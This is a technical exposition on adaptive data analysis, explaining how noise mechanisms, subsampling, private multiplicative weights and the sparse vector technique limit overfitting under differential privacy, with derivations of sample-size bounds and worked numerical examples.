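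This condition and sample accuracy are together sufficient for population accuracy. The condition is also necessary, up to constant factors and one additional query. If transcripts with a large loss are too common, the analyst can use the extra query to separate the data points that the transcript made more likely from those it made less likely. The empirical and population answers to that query differ by an amount proportional to the loss, so no answer can be close to both.

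Differential privacy implies local statistical stability, but the converse is false. For example, an algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen row in full is stable but not private. A random point of the sample is the published one with probability 1/n and otherwise still follows P, so the stability loss is at most 1/n and the row is of little use to an analyst who wants to overfit. More generally, Ligett and Shenfeld show that a mechanism whose output depends on only m of the n data points is stable with an ε of order √(m·ln(n/δ)/n).

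In principle, a mechanism could protect against overfitting without protecting anyone's privacy, and might need less noise to do so. But local statistical stability is hard to verify because it depends on P, which the designer does not know. For a sequence of adaptive queries, the composition theorems of Ligett and Shenfeld also require each step to be stable under every posterior distribution that the earlier answers could have produced. Differential privacy does not depend on P, so a designer can check it from the algorithm alone. The basic mechanisms that Ligett and Shenfeld offer as examples are private ones that add Laplace or Gaussian noise.

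## Adding noise to every answer

The simplest mechanism that meets both conditions of the transfer theorem adds a random number with mean zero to each empirical answer. Researchers had used this mechanism for years to protect the privacy of individuals in a dataset before Dwork and colleagues showed that it also limits overfitting. An analyst who receives exact empirical answers can overfit badly once the number of queries k is comparable to the sample size n. Suitable noise keeps the answers accurate to within a fixed error α until k is comparable to n².

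### The procedure

1. Fix the number of queries k, the acceptable error α and the acceptable failure probability β.
2. Work out how far one data point can move an answer. A query has values between 0 and 1, and the empirical answer averages n of them, so changing one point moves the answer by at most 1/n.
3. Choose ε and δ for the whole interaction. The transfer theorem adds e^ε − 1 to the error on the sample, so ε must be smaller than α. For δ = 0, Dwork and colleagues use ε = α/2. A positive δ must be much smaller than β.
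4. Calculate the scale of the noise from n, k, ε and δ.
5. For each query, compute the empirical answer, draw fresh noise and return the sum.
6. Stop after k answers.

If the noise from step 4 is too large for an error of α, the analyst needs more data, fewer queries or a larger α. Step 5 takes one pass over the sample and one random number, and the mechanism needs no information about how the analyst chose the query. If a noisy answer falls below 0 or above 1, the mechanism can replace it with 0 or 1 respectively without reducing privacy or accuracy.

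Step 6 is necessary because an analyst can send the same query k times and average the answers, which reduces the noise by a factor of √k. Even if the mechanism stores and repeats its answers, the analyst can get around this by changing the query very slightly each time. The noise therefore has to grow at least in proportion to √k to give the same protection over longer interactions. The mechanism also needs k, or an upper limit on it, before it gives the first answer.

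### Laplace noise

The Laplace distribution with scale b has density e^(−|z|/b)/(2b), which falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. A draw from this distribution is further than t from zero with probability e^(−t/b).

Suppose two samples S and S′ differ in one data point. Their empirical answers to a query differ by at most 1/n. The mechanism returns the same number from both only if the two noise values differ by the same amount as the empirical answers. The Laplace densities at two such values differ by a factor of at most e^(1/(nb)), so a single answer is (ε₀, 0)-differentially private with ε₀ = 1/(nb).

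For k answers, simple addition gives a total of ε = kε₀ = k/(nb). The scale must then be

b = k/(nε).

The advanced composition theorem gives a total of about √(2k·ln(1/δ))·ε₀ when ε₀ is small, so a much smaller scale is enough:

b ≈ √(2k·ln(1/δ))/(nε).

With n = 100,000, k = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, simple addition requires a noise scale of 1, which makes the answers worthless because the true values all lie between 0 and 1. Advanced composition requires a scale of only 0.053.

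### Sample sizes

For population accuracy α, both ε and the largest noise value must be of order α. All k Laplace variables stay within b·ln(k/β) of zero with probability at least 1 − β. With the scale from simple addition, this condition becomes

n of order k·ln(k/β)/α².

Dwork and colleagues derive this sample size for δ = 0, and it is no better than that of sample splitting. The improvement comes from advanced composition, which gives

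n of order √(k·ln(1/δ))·ln(k/β)/α².

The choice of δ now depends on the proof of the transfer theorem. The moment argument needs δ so small that ln(1/δ) is of order ln(k/β)/α. The square root of this term adds a factor of 1/√α to the sample size, which then grows as √k/α^2.5, apart from logarithms. Bassily and colleagues reduced this to √k/α², because the monitor argument only needs δ to be a small multiple of αβ. For k = 10,000 and α = β = 0.05, √ln(1/δ) is about 34 with the moment argument and about 3 with the monitor argument.

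The 1/α² factor cannot be improved, since even one fixed query needs about 1/α² data points. The growth with √k is also essentially unavoidable if nothing is assumed about the analyst. The noise depends only on how much one data point can change the query's answer, which is at most 1/n, so √k/α² data points also suffice for variances and other statistics with the same limit.

### Gaussian noise

For long interactions, normally distributed noise is usually better than Laplace noise. Let σ be its standard deviation. The analysis follows the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability densities of the returned answer under S and under S′. If the two empirical answers differ by the full 1/n, this loss itself has a normal distribution, with mean 1/(2n²σ²) and standard deviation 1/(nσ). Over k such answers the means and the variances add up, so the total loss has mean

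ρ = k/(2n²σ²)

and standard deviation √(2ρ). There is no upper limit on the loss, so Gaussian noise never satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0. But a loss far above the mean is rare, and a small δ covers it. For any δ between 0 and 1, Jung and colleagues use the conversion

ε = ρ + 2·√( ρ·ln(√(πρ)/δ) ),

which Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke derived from a variant of differential privacy called zero-concentrated differential privacy. In this variant the values of ρ for successive answers simply add up, even if the analyst chooses the queries adaptively.

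By the same accounting, Laplace noise with scale b gives as much privacy as Gaussian noise with σ = b. In the example above, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, b and σ are both about 0.045, and half of the errors exceed 0.031 under either distribution. But the guarantee concerns the largest of 10,000 errors, which stays below 0.21 for Gaussian noise and below 0.55 for Laplace noise with 95% confidence. The bound is larger for Laplace noise because the largest of k errors grows with ln k, compared with roughly √(2·ln k) for Gaussian noise. Laplace noise is still useful when an application requires δ = 0.

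Jung and colleagues combine the Gaussian mechanism with their transfer theorem. If z is the number for which a standard normal variable is further than z from zero with probability δ/k, then all k answers are within α of the population answers with probability at least 1 − β, where

α = min over σ and δ of { zσ + (e^ε − 1) + 6δ/β }

and ε comes from the conversion formula. The term zσ is the largest noise, e^ε − 1 is the possible overfitting, and 6δ/β comes from the free parameters c and d of the transfer theorem. Anyone can evaluate this bound numerically. For n = 100,000, k = 10,000 and β = 0.05, the best choice is σ ≈ 0.0275 and δ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, which gives

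0.156 + 0.132 + 0.017 ≈ 0.305.

The noise and the overfitting contribute about equally to the error because the bound is smallest when they are equal. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is roughly σ + √k/(nσ), and its two terms are equal at σ = k^(1/4)/√n. Smith gives this standard deviation as a simple rule, and here it is 0.032. The error is then of order k^(1/4)/√n, so the sample size needed for a fixed error α is again of order √k/α².

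### The majority-vote attack with noisy answers

The majority-vote attack on coin-flip data shows the effect of the noise. The analyst proceeds as before, but the mechanism now adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every answer.

Let D be a feature's agreement rate in the sample minus one half. D is roughly normal with standard deviation s = 1/(2√n), which is 0.005 for n = 10,000. The analyst sees D + Z, where Z is the noise, and flips the feature if this sum is negative.

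- On average, D is the fraction s²/(s² + σ²) of the sum that the analyst sees.
- The average size of the sum, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π)·√(s² + σ²).
- After flipping, the average advantage of a feature in the sample is the product of the two, √(2/π)·s²/√(s² + σ²).

Without noise the advantage would be √(2/π)·s. The noise therefore divides it by √(1 + σ²/s²), which equals √(1 + 4nσ²). The rest of the earlier calculation does not change, so the vote's accuracy on the sample is

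Φ( 0.8·√(k/n) / √(1 + 4nσ²) ).

The table shows calculated values for n = k = 10,000. The reported accuracy equals the accuracy on the sample plus one more noise value, and the true accuracy is always 50%.

| σ | Vote's accuracy on the sample | Overfitting | Limit on the largest noise in 10,000 answers, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 28.8 points | 0 points |
| 0.005 | 71.4% | 21.4 points | 2.3 points |
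| 0.01 | 63.9% | 13.9 points | 4.6 points |
| 0.02 | 57.7% | 7.7 points | 9.1 points |
| 0.05 | 53.2% | 3.2 points | 22.8 points |
| 0.1 | 51.6% | 1.6 points | 45.6 points |

At σ = 0.02, the noise is four times as large as the typical accidental deviation in the sample, so the analyst turns 42% of the features the wrong way. These features cancel most of the advantage of the others. But the error in answers about single features, which was at most 2.5 points without noise, can now exceed 9 points.

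For larger σ the overfitting is close to √k/(2πnσ), so it falls as the noise rises. For the final answer, the two are equal at σ = k^(1/4)/√(2πn), which is 0.04 in this example, and each then contributes about 4 points. No other choice of σ makes the typical error of the final answer much smaller. The attack therefore confirms that with Gaussian noise the sample must grow with √k, and that this growth is not the result of a loose proof. For 10,000 features, keeping both the overfitting and the standard deviation of the noise at 5 points takes about 6,400 data points. With exact answers, keeping the overfitting at that level takes 400,000.

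The guarantees for arbitrary analysts are much weaker than the results in the table. For n = k = 10,000 and σ = 0.05, ρ is 0.02, and with δ = 10⁻⁴ the conversion gives ε ≈ 0.81. The error bound from the transfer theorem is then above 1, so it guarantees nothing. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020) obtains tighter limits from mutual information, which measures how much the transcript reveals about the sample. Gaussian noise keeps it to at most ρn nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), or 200 nats here. The paper's bound on the root-mean-square overfitting of any query that the analyst computes from the transcript is then 10 points. The majority vote overfits by 3.2 points. A bound that holds with 95% confidence, obtained from Chebyshev's inequality, is about 4.5 times as large as the 10 points.

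To see how much of the remaining gap comes from loose proofs, Rogers and colleagues attacked the Gaussian mechanism with a stronger query than the majority vote. They proved that, on random data with entries of +1 and −1, this query maximizes the error for an analyst who knows each feature's correlation with the label in the sample. They ran the attack 100 times for each setting, with 5,000 data points and up to 50,000 features. The root-mean-square error came within a factor of 2.5 of their upper bound. Better proofs could therefore improve the worst-case bound on this error by at most a factor of 2.5 in the settings they tested. Larger gains would need a different mechanism or an assumption about the analyst.

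### Noise compared with sample splitting

The error of sample splitting grows as √(k/n), whereas the error of the Gaussian mechanism grows as k^(1/4)/√n. The Gaussian mechanism is therefore more accurate for large k. For small k, sample splitting is more accurate because its constant factor is smaller.

Jung and colleagues and Rogers and colleagues both plot how many queries each method can answer with 95% confidence that no error exceeds 0.1. Rogers and colleagues find that even carefully optimised bounds for noise overtake splitting only when the dataset and the number of queries are both large, which they regard as a major reason why practitioners had not adopted the technique. Jung and colleagues find that their own bound overtakes splitting at much smaller dataset sizes than an optimised version of the monitor bound does.

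For a more exact comparison, the next table gives sample sizes calculated from the formulas for an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence. The column for splitting uses Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound, and the column for noise uses the bound of Jung and colleagues with the best σ and δ. For reference, the last column gives the sample size required for exact answers when the analyst fixes all queries in advance.

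| Queries (k) | Sample splitting | Gaussian noise | Queries fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41,000 | 79,000 | 410 |
| 1,000 | 530,000 | 270,000 | 530 |
| 10,000 | 6.4 million | 920,000 | 640 |
| 100,000 | 76 million | 3.1 million | 760 |

By this calculation, the two methods need the same amount of data, about 145,000 points, to answer about 300 queries. With the optimised monitor bound and the same formula for ε, they would need the same amount only at about 1,700 queries and 930,000 data points. The better proof makes noise worthwhile for datasets about a sixth as large, with the same mechanism. With a million data points, an analyst can ask about 11,700 queries under the Gaussian mechanism and about 1,800 under splitting.

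For smaller datasets, noise can have the better guarantee and still be of little use. With n = 100,000 and k = 10,000, splitting leaves ten data points for each query and guarantees an error of at most 0.80, while the Gaussian mechanism guarantees at most 0.305. An interval of 0.305 on either side of an answer covers more than half of the possible range, and with less data the noise becomes wider than the range. Answering 10,000 queries with an error of at most 0.05 takes about 3.7 million data points with noise, compared with 26 million with splitting.

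These figures are for the case in which every query depends on all the earlier ones. Splitting needs far less data when the analyst knows that only a few queries depend on earlier ones. The Gaussian mechanism neither uses nor requires this knowledge, and with it, research groups that share a dataset need to agree only on a total number of queries.

### Noise matched to the variance of a query

The noise in the standard mechanism is the same for every query, because it has to mask the largest possible effect of one data point. This noise is excessive when a query varies little across the population. Suppose the true answer is 1%, as it might be for the prevalence of a rare disease. The standard deviation of the query is then about 0.1, and the mean of 100,000 independent data points would typically be off by only 0.0003. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.0275 would make the answer useless, since it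 could easily come out as −2% or 5%. Comparing two classifiers that agree on nearly all inputs raises the same problem, as do features that are almost always zero.

Feldman and Steinke (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis*, scale the noise to each query. Their mechanism computes the empirical answer q(S) and the variance v of the query's values over the sample. It then returns

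q(S) + ξ·√(max{ v/t, k/n² }),

where ξ is a standard normal variable and t = n·√(2·ln(2k)/k). The term k/n² keeps the noise from vanishing when the variance is tiny or zero. For n = 100,000 and k = 10,000, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0075 for a query with an answer of 50% and 0.0015 for one with an answer of 1%. It never falls below 0.001.

This mechanism does not satisfy differential privacy with useful parameters. If a query is 0 on every point in the sample and one point is replaced by a point where the query is 1, the answer changes by 1/n, while the noise has a standard deviation of only √k/n. If the analyst repeats this query k times, ρ is 1/2, regardless of n and k. With δ = 10⁻⁶, this corresponds to an ε of almost 6, which is too large for the transfer theorem to give a nontrivial bound.

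Feldman and Steinke therefore use a form of stability that averages over the data points. They measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the mechanism's output on the full sample and its output with one point removed, then average over all n points. Removing point xᵢ moves the empirical answer by roughly (q(xᵢ) − q(S))/n, and the square of this shift averages v/n². For Gaussian noise with variance v/t, the divergence is the squared shift divided by twice the noise variance, or t/(2n²) on average. The query's variance v cancels out, which is why the noise can shrink with it. The full proof also accounts for the change in the noise level and gives t/n².

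This average stability adds up over adaptive queries, so the total for k answers is at most kt/n². Multiplying by n gives a limit of kt/n on the mutual information between the sample and the transcript, which is about 445 nats for the values above. Low mutual information implies that queries computed from the transcript have similar averages on the sample and the population. Average stability would be a poor definition of privacy because, as Feldman and Steinke point out, it cannot distinguish a mechanism that protects everyone well from one that protects all but one person and exposes that person completely. This difference hardly matters for overfitting.

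For τ = √(√(2k·ln(2k))/n), they prove that the error of each answer is of order τ times the query's standard deviation, or τ² if that is larger. This is about as accurate as answering each query with n/√k fresh data points. Bassily and Freund had already used typical stability to analyse noise scaled to the standard deviation, but the sample size they needed grew with k as fast as it does in sample splitting.

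The result has two weaknesses. The first is that it limits the largest relative error only on average, by a factor of 4. A statement with 90% confidence requires Markov's inequality, which raises the factor to 40. For n = 100,000 and k = 10,000, τ is 0.067, so the 90% guarantee for a query with an answer of 50% is an error of at most 1.3, which is too large to be informative. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 18 million data points, whereas fixed noise needs 920,000 under the bound of Jung and colleagues, even at 95% confidence. The second weakness is the term τ², which does not shrink with the variance. An earlier but considerably more complicated mechanism by the same two researchers avoids both problems. It divides the sample into groups, computes the query's mean in each and returns a differentially private approximation to the median of these means.

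### Random subsamples in place of noise

Blanc (2023), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, shows that a mechanism can do without added noise if it looks at a fresh random part of the sample for each query. To answer a statistical query q, his mechanism proceeds as follows:

1. Draw m data points at random from the sample, with replacement.
2. For each drawn point x, cast a vote that is 1 with probability q(x) and 0 otherwise.
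3. Return the share of votes that are 1.

The subsamples for different queries may overlap, unlike the parts in sample splitting. With n = k = 10,000, splitting leaves one data point for each query, whereas Blanc's mechanism can use several hundred. In the majority-vote attack, where all answers are close to one half, the share of votes varies around the empirical answer with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√m). For m = 625 this is 0.02, so the subsample limits overfitting as much as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02. The majority vote's accuracy on the sample is again about 58%.

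The noise from voting also adapts automatically to a query's variance. If the empirical answer is p, the standard deviation of the share is √(p(1 − p)/m), which is small when p is close to 0 or 1. This standard deviation can be larger than necessary for queries with values strictly between 0 and 1. For example, a query that equals 1/2 on every data point has no variance, but its votes are still coin flips, and calibrated noise would be much smaller.

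As with calibrated noise, differential privacy cannot explain why the mechanism works. A query can be 0 on every point of S and 1 on one point of a neighbouring sample S′. A single vote on that query is never 1 on S but is 1 with probability 1/n on S′. Multiplying 0 by e^ε still gives 0, so δ must be at least 1/n for each vote. An analysis based on differential privacy would allow only about n one-vote queries, whereas Blanc proves that the mechanism can handle about n².

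His proof again averages over data points. The vote depends strongly on the special point in S′, but a randomly removed point is the special one with a probability of only 1/n. For technical reasons, the proof removes a random half of the sample instead of one point, and compares the vote on the full sample with a vote on the remaining half. Each vote therefore reveals at most 4/n nats about the sample, however the analyst chose the query. With n = 100,000, k = 10,000 and m = 1,000, the ten million votes reveal at most 400 nats. By the bound that Rogers and colleagues use, the root-mean-square overfitting of any later query is at most about 4.5 points. The random choice of votes adds a standard deviation of up to 1.6 points to each answer.

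For an error of τ times the standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), where p now stands for the population answer, or τ² if that is larger, Blanc's mechanism needs

n of order √( k·ln(k/β)·ln(1/β) )/τ².

The sample size needed with calibrated noise depends on k in a similar way, but it grows in proportion to 1/β, while in Blanc's result it depends on β only through logarithms. A bound on mutual information alone would not give this improvement, because it limits only the average overfitting. Blanc needs a further argument to show that large errors are sufficiently rare.

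The mechanism is also fast, because each query requires only about n/√k data points, or 1,000 out of 100,000 in the example. The analyst does not have to fix m in advance, because the guarantee depends on the total number of votes over all queries. An analyst who wants to know whether an answer is close to some value can draw votes one at a time, stop as soon as the difference is clear and save the remaining votes for other queries.

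Blanc's theorem applies not only to averages but to any function of w randomly drawn data points with at most r possible outputs, and it requires a sample of order w·√(kr). The output can be a category, such as which of five models does best on 20 random rows. Without the theorem, a designer would have to invent a suitable kind of noise for such outputs. Blanc notes that many common methods already work on random subsamples, such as stochastic gradient descent, which trains a model on small random batches. These methods get the guarantee unchanged if each step returns one of only a few possible values, which excludes gradients recorded to many decimal places.

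If the error does not have to shrink with the variance, a mechanism by Yuval Dagan and Gil Kur needs the smallest sample size that Blanc reports. It returns to adding noise to the exact empirical answer, but draws the noise from a carefully constructed bounded distribution, so even the largest of k noise values stays within the bound. This removes the factor of √ln k and leaves a sample size of order √(k·ln(1/(αβ)))/α² for most values of the parameters. The sample size for Blanc's mechanism grows slightly more slowly as α shrinks, but slightly faster as k grows or β shrinks.

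## Private multiplicative weights: answering from a proxy distribution

The answers to many queries follow from earlier answers. An analyst who knows the share of men in a dataset, and the share of smokers among men and among women, can work out the overall share of smokers. A mechanism that still answers this last query by adding fresh noise to the true value weakens its privacy guarantee unnecessarily. In 2010 Hardt and Rothblum's *A Multiplicative Weights Mechanism for Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis* presented private multiplicative weights, a mechanism that answers from what it has already released when it can. It keeps a public guess at the whole distribution of the data, called the proxy distribution, and checks this guess against the sample. The privacy guarantee weakens substantially only when the guess is wrong. The maximum number of wrong guesses does not depend on k, so the required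 sample size grows with log k instead of √k. Dwork and colleagues used this mechanism for the main result of their first paper, that an analyst can ask a number of adaptive queries nearly exponential in n.

### The procedure

The set X of possible data points must be finite. A proxy distribution p gives each point x in X a weight p(x), and the weights add up to 1. Its answer to a query q is the weighted average q(p), which is the sum of p(x)·q(x) over all x. The mechanism also needs a threshold α and a small positive step size η.

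1. Start with the uniform distribution, which gives every possible data point the weight 1/|X|.
2. When a query q arrives, compute the proxy's answer q(p).
3. Test whether q(p) is within α of the empirical answer q(S), adding noise to the comparison.
4. If the test passes, return q(p) and leave the proxy as it is.
5. If the test fails, return q(S) plus fresh noise, and update the proxy. If its answer was too low, multiply the weight of each point x by e^(ηq(x)). If its answer was too high, multiply by e^(−ηq(x)). Then divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
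6. Stop after k queries, or when the number of updates reaches a limit set in advance.

Suppose the proxy distribution gives too low an answer to a yes-or-no query such as "is this person a smoker?" The update raises the weight of every possible record of a smoker by the same factor, and rescaling then lowers the weight of every other record. Records with the same answer to the query keep their relative weights.

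Anyone with the transcript can reproduce the proxy, because its starting point is fixed and each update depends only on a query and a released answer. Returning q(p) therefore reveals nothing about the sample beyond the fact that the test passed.

Hardt and Rothblum use a single noisy value for both the test and the returned answer, and their mechanism aborts if it makes more than n·√(log|X|) updates. The text of their paper describes the direction of the update correctly, but the pseudocode swaps the two cases, so an implementation copied from the pseudocode would move the proxy away from the data.

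Continuous data have to be rounded to a finite grid first. Ullman (2015) notes in *Private Multiplicative Weights Beyond Linear Queries* that for points in d dimensions, a grid of about (d/α)^d points, up to a constant factor in the exponent, is typically fine enough. Since the required sample size depends on |X| only through log|X|, such a grid requires little extra data, although it can greatly increase computing time.

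### Why the number of updates is limited

Hardt and Rothblum's proof follows a single number, the relative entropy between the data and the proxy. Let s(x) be the fraction of the sample equal to x. The relative entropy is

D(s‖p) = Σ s(x)·log( s(x)/p(x) ),

with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

At the start every p(x) is 1/|X|, so D(s‖p) equals log|X| minus the entropy of s. This is at most log|X| because entropy is never negative.

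Now suppose a test without noise fails because the proxy's answer is too high, so that q(p) − q(S) > α. The new weights are p′(x) = p(x)·e^(−ηq(x))/Z, where Z is the sum that rescales them. The relative entropy falls by

D(s‖p) − D(s‖p′) = Σ s(x)·log( p′(x)/p(x) ) = −η·q(S) − log Z.

To bound Z, use the inequality e^(−y) ≤ 1 − y + y², which holds for all y ≥ 0. Since q(x) is at most 1,

Z ≤ 1 − η·q(p) + η², and therefore log Z ≤ −η·q(p) + η².

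Putting the two together, the fall is at least

η·( q(p) − q(S) ) − η² > ηα − η².

The right-hand side is largest at η = α/2, where it equals α²/4. If the proxy's answer was too low, the same proof works with 1 − q in place of q, because multiplying by e^(−η(1 − q(x))) or by e^(ηq(x)) gives the same weights after rescaling.

So the relative entropy starts at log|X| or less, falls by at least α²/4 with each update, and can never drop below zero. The number of updates is at most

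m = 4·log|X|/α².

This bound doesn't depend on the number of queries, k, or on the analyst's strategy. Even an analyst who knows the sample exactly and searches for queries on which the proxy is wrong will run out of them after at most m updates. The bound only helps when k is larger than m, because there can't be more updates than queries.

Roth (2017), in *The Multiplicative Weights Algorithm*, reaches the same number from the theory of online learning, where the update rule has a longer history. In each round, a learner spreads a bet over several actions, then finds out what each action lost. If the learner always bets everything on the action with the smallest total loss so far, and two actions lose in alternate rounds, the learner may pick the loser every time and lose twice as much as someone who stuck to either one. Multiplicative weights instead shifts the bet gradually. Ullman (2017),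 in *Private Multiplicative Weights*, illustrates the rule with a dollar divided equally among four financiers, who lose 80%, 60%, 10% and 40% of their shares on the first day. The total loss is 47.5 cents, and on the second day the rule moves money towards those who lost less.

For any sequence of losses between 0 and 1, the learner's average loss over T rounds exceeds that of the best fixed bet by at most 2·√(ln(d)/T), where d is the number of actions. To apply this to queries, we treat each possible data point as an action and the proxy as the learner's bet, and count only the rounds with an update. The loss of point x is q(x) if the proxy's answer was too high and 1 − q(x) if it was too low. The empirical distribution is a fixed bet whose loss is more than α below the proxy's in every round. Over m updates, the average difference is therefore more than α but at most 2·√(ln|X|/m), which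 again gives m ≤ 4·ln|X|/α².

The constant 4 can be improved. By Hoeffding's lemma, the estimate behind Hoeffding's inequality, we can replace η² with η²/8 in the bound on log Z. The best step size is then 4α, each update lowers the relative entropy by at least 2α², and the maximum number of updates falls by a factor of eight.

### An example with four types

Suppose each data point is one of four types, A, B, C or D, and that 70% of the sample is type A and 10% is each of the other types. The threshold is 0.2, the step size is 0.1 and there is no noise. The analyst repeatedly asks for the share of type A. The proxy starts with a weight of 0.25 on each type, so its first answer is too low by 0.45.

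Each update multiplies the odds of type A in the proxy by e^0.1, or about 1.105. The odds start at 1 to 3 and must reach 1 to 1 for the proxy's answer to be 0.5, which is within 0.2 of the truth. This takes ln(3)/0.1 ≈ 10.99 updates, which rounds up to 11.

| Updates made | Proxy weight of A | Proxy weight of B, C and D, each | Error on the query | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.450 | 0.446 |
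| 1 | 0.269 | 0.244 | 0.431 | 0.402 |
| 5 | 0.355 | 0.215 | 0.345 | 0.246 |
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.103 |
| 11 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.1997 | 0.082 |

The general bound allows 4·ln(4)/0.2² ≈ 138 updates. The proxy needs far fewer, partly because the relative entropy starts at 0.446 instead of the maximum of ln(4) ≈ 1.386. Each update also lowers the relative entropy by between 0.021 and 0.044, more than the guaranteed 0.01, because the error is well above the threshold for most of the run. With the larger step size of 0.8 from Hoeffding's lemma, two updates are enough and the bound falls to 17.

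After the eleventh update, no query can fail the test. The proxy gives type A about 0.1997 too little weight and the other types the same amount too much in total, so the error on any query with values between 0 and 1 is at most about 0.1997. The mechanism could answer a million more queries about the four types without another update.

Oddly, repeating a query can also produce a worse answer. In the example, the analyst receives the exact answer, 0.7, eleven times, then on the twelfth request receives 0.50, which is less accurate but still within the threshold. A mechanism can mostly avoid this by reweighting several times towards the same released answer, until the proxy agrees with it to within the threshold. These extra steps use only information that is already public, so by the post-processing property they cause no further privacy loss.

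### The sparse vector technique

Private multiplicative weights performs one test per query, so it would offer no advantage if every test counted as a separate private answer. The sparse vector technique runs a long series of tests while using roughly as much of the privacy budget as the failed tests alone would require. Its name refers to the list of test results, in which failures are rare.

Let e_i(S) = |q_i(S) − q_i(p)| be the proxy's error on query i. Changing one data point changes this error by at most 1/n. In the usual form of the technique, the mechanism does the following:

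1. Add Laplace noise of scale 2/(nε₀) to the threshold, once.
2. For each query, add fresh Laplace noise of scale 4/(nε₀) to the error e_i(S), and compare the result with the noisy threshold.
3. Report a pass as long as the noisy error is below the noisy threshold. At the first failure, report it and stop.

The whole run is (ε₀, 0)-differentially private, no matter how many tests pass before the first failure. To see why, consider the outcome in which tests 1 to j − 1 pass and test j fails. The analyst has then seen the same answers whichever sample the mechanism holds, so the queries and the proxy are also the same. Fix the noise in the first j − 1 tests, and let g be the largest noisy error among them. The outcome occurs exactly when the noisy threshold is above g and no higher than the noisy error in test j.

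When one data point changes, each of the first j − 1 errors moves by at most 1/n, so their maximum g also moves by at most 1/n. If the noise in the threshold moves by the same amount as g, all the early tests still pass. The noise in test j then has to move by at most 2/n for that test to fail as before. With the scales above, each of these two shifts changes a Laplace density by a factor of at most e^(ε₀/2). The probability of the outcome therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε₀, which does not depend on j.

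When a test fails, the mechanism releases a noisy empirical answer, updates the proxy and starts a new run of tests with fresh noise in the threshold. The total privacy loss comes from at most m + 1 runs of tests and m released answers, and it grows with √m by the advanced composition theorem.

Hardt and Rothblum, who add no noise to the threshold, gave a different proof, which they call a "pay as you go" analysis. Their main concern was that the timing of the updates might reveal something about the data. They call a round borderline if the noise brings the measured error close to the threshold or above it. In any other round, the test passes with either of two neighbouring samples, so nothing leaks. A borderline round loses some privacy, but it leads to an update with probability at least 1/6. Since the number of updates is limited, the number of borderline rounds is very likely to be limited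 too.

The noise makes the tests slightly unreliable. In the version that Ullman (2015) uses, with high probability over the whole series, every test fails if the error is at least α, passes if it is at most α/2, and may do either in between. An update therefore guarantees only that the true error was above α/2, so the maximum number of updates is 16·log|X|/α² instead of 4·log|X|/α². For T failed tests among k queries, this version needs a sample of order √T·log k.

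The technique can use guesses from sources other than a proxy distribution. Dwork and colleagues describe it as an algorithm that receives a query and a guess at its answer. Thresholdout, a mechanism for reusing a holdout set, takes its guesses from a training set.

### The sample size

The required sample size follows from three conditions.

- The noise in all k tests must be small compared with α. The largest of k Laplace variables of scale 4/(nε₀) is at most 4·ln(k/β)/(nε₀) with probability at least 1 − β. So n must be of order log(k/β)/(αε₀).
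- The privacy parameters of all the runs and releases must combine to a total of ε. By advanced composition, ε₀ is then of order ε/√(m·log(1/δ)).
- The transfer theorem requires ε to be of order α.

Substituting the second and third conditions into the first gives a sample size of order √(m·log(1/δ))·log(k/β)/α². With m of order log|X|/α², this becomes

n of order √( log|X|·log(1/δ) )·log(k/β)/α³.

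Leaving out β and δ, private multiplicative weights needs a sample size of order √(log|X|)·log(k)/α³, the rate that Bassily and colleagues report. Independent noise needs a sample size of order √k/α², which does not depend on |X|. Squaring the number of queries doubles the sample size for private multiplicative weights but multiplies it by √k for independent noise. Doubling the number of attributes recorded about each person doubles log|X|, which raises the sample size for private multiplicative weights by about 41%.

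The third factor of 1/α comes from the transfer theorem. For privacy alone, with ε held constant, the sample size is of order √(log|X|)·log(k)/α². One factor of 1/α comes from keeping the noise smaller than α, and the other comes from √m. Dwork and colleagues' first analysis gave a sample size of order √(log|X|)·(log k)^1.5/α^3.5. Bassily and colleagues' better transfer theorem removed the extra factor of √(log(k)/α).

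Apart from constants and smaller logarithmic factors, private multiplicative weights needs less data than independent noise when k is larger than log|X|·(log k)²/α², which can be very large when α is small. By Roth's calculation, the error of private multiplicative weights falls as n^(−1/3) as the sample grows, while the error of independent noise is of order k^(1/4)/√n. With k fixed, halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data with private multiplicative weights and four times as much with independent noise. An analyst with a large dataset and a moderate number of queries is better off with independent noise.

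### A short list of updates determines everything

The proxy has |X| weights, which may be an astronomical number, but it can't take arbitrary shapes. After m updates, the logarithm of the weight of a point x is

log p(x) = c + η·( ±q₁(x) ± q₂(x) … ± q_m(x) ),

where q₁, …, q_m are the queries that led to updates, each sign records the direction of an update, and c is the same for every x. A list of m queries and m signs therefore fixes all the weights. In this sense the proxy is low-dimensional, and the list is short enough to limit how much the transcript can reveal about the sample.

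In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used this observation to prove, without using differential privacy, that such mechanisms do not overfit. They gave the details for a related mechanism and remarked that private multiplicative weights allows the same argument with better bounds. The mechanism adds no noise. When the proxy is off by more than α, the mechanism returns the empirical answer rounded to the nearest multiple of α. Rounding moves the answer by at most α/2, so the update still goes in the right direction.

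Suppose first that the analyst uses no randomness. For every update, write down the number of the round and the rounded answer. Someone who has this list, but not the sample, can reconstruct the complete transcript:

1. The analyst's first query is fixed, and so is the first proxy.
2. If the current round is on the list, read the answer from the list and update the proxy. If it is not, the answer is the proxy's own.
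3. The answers so far determine the analyst's next query. Repeat until round k.

Each entry has k possible rounds and about 1/α possible answers, so there are about (k/α)^m possible lists, and hence about that many possible transcripts. The transcript holds at most about m·log₂(k/α) bits.

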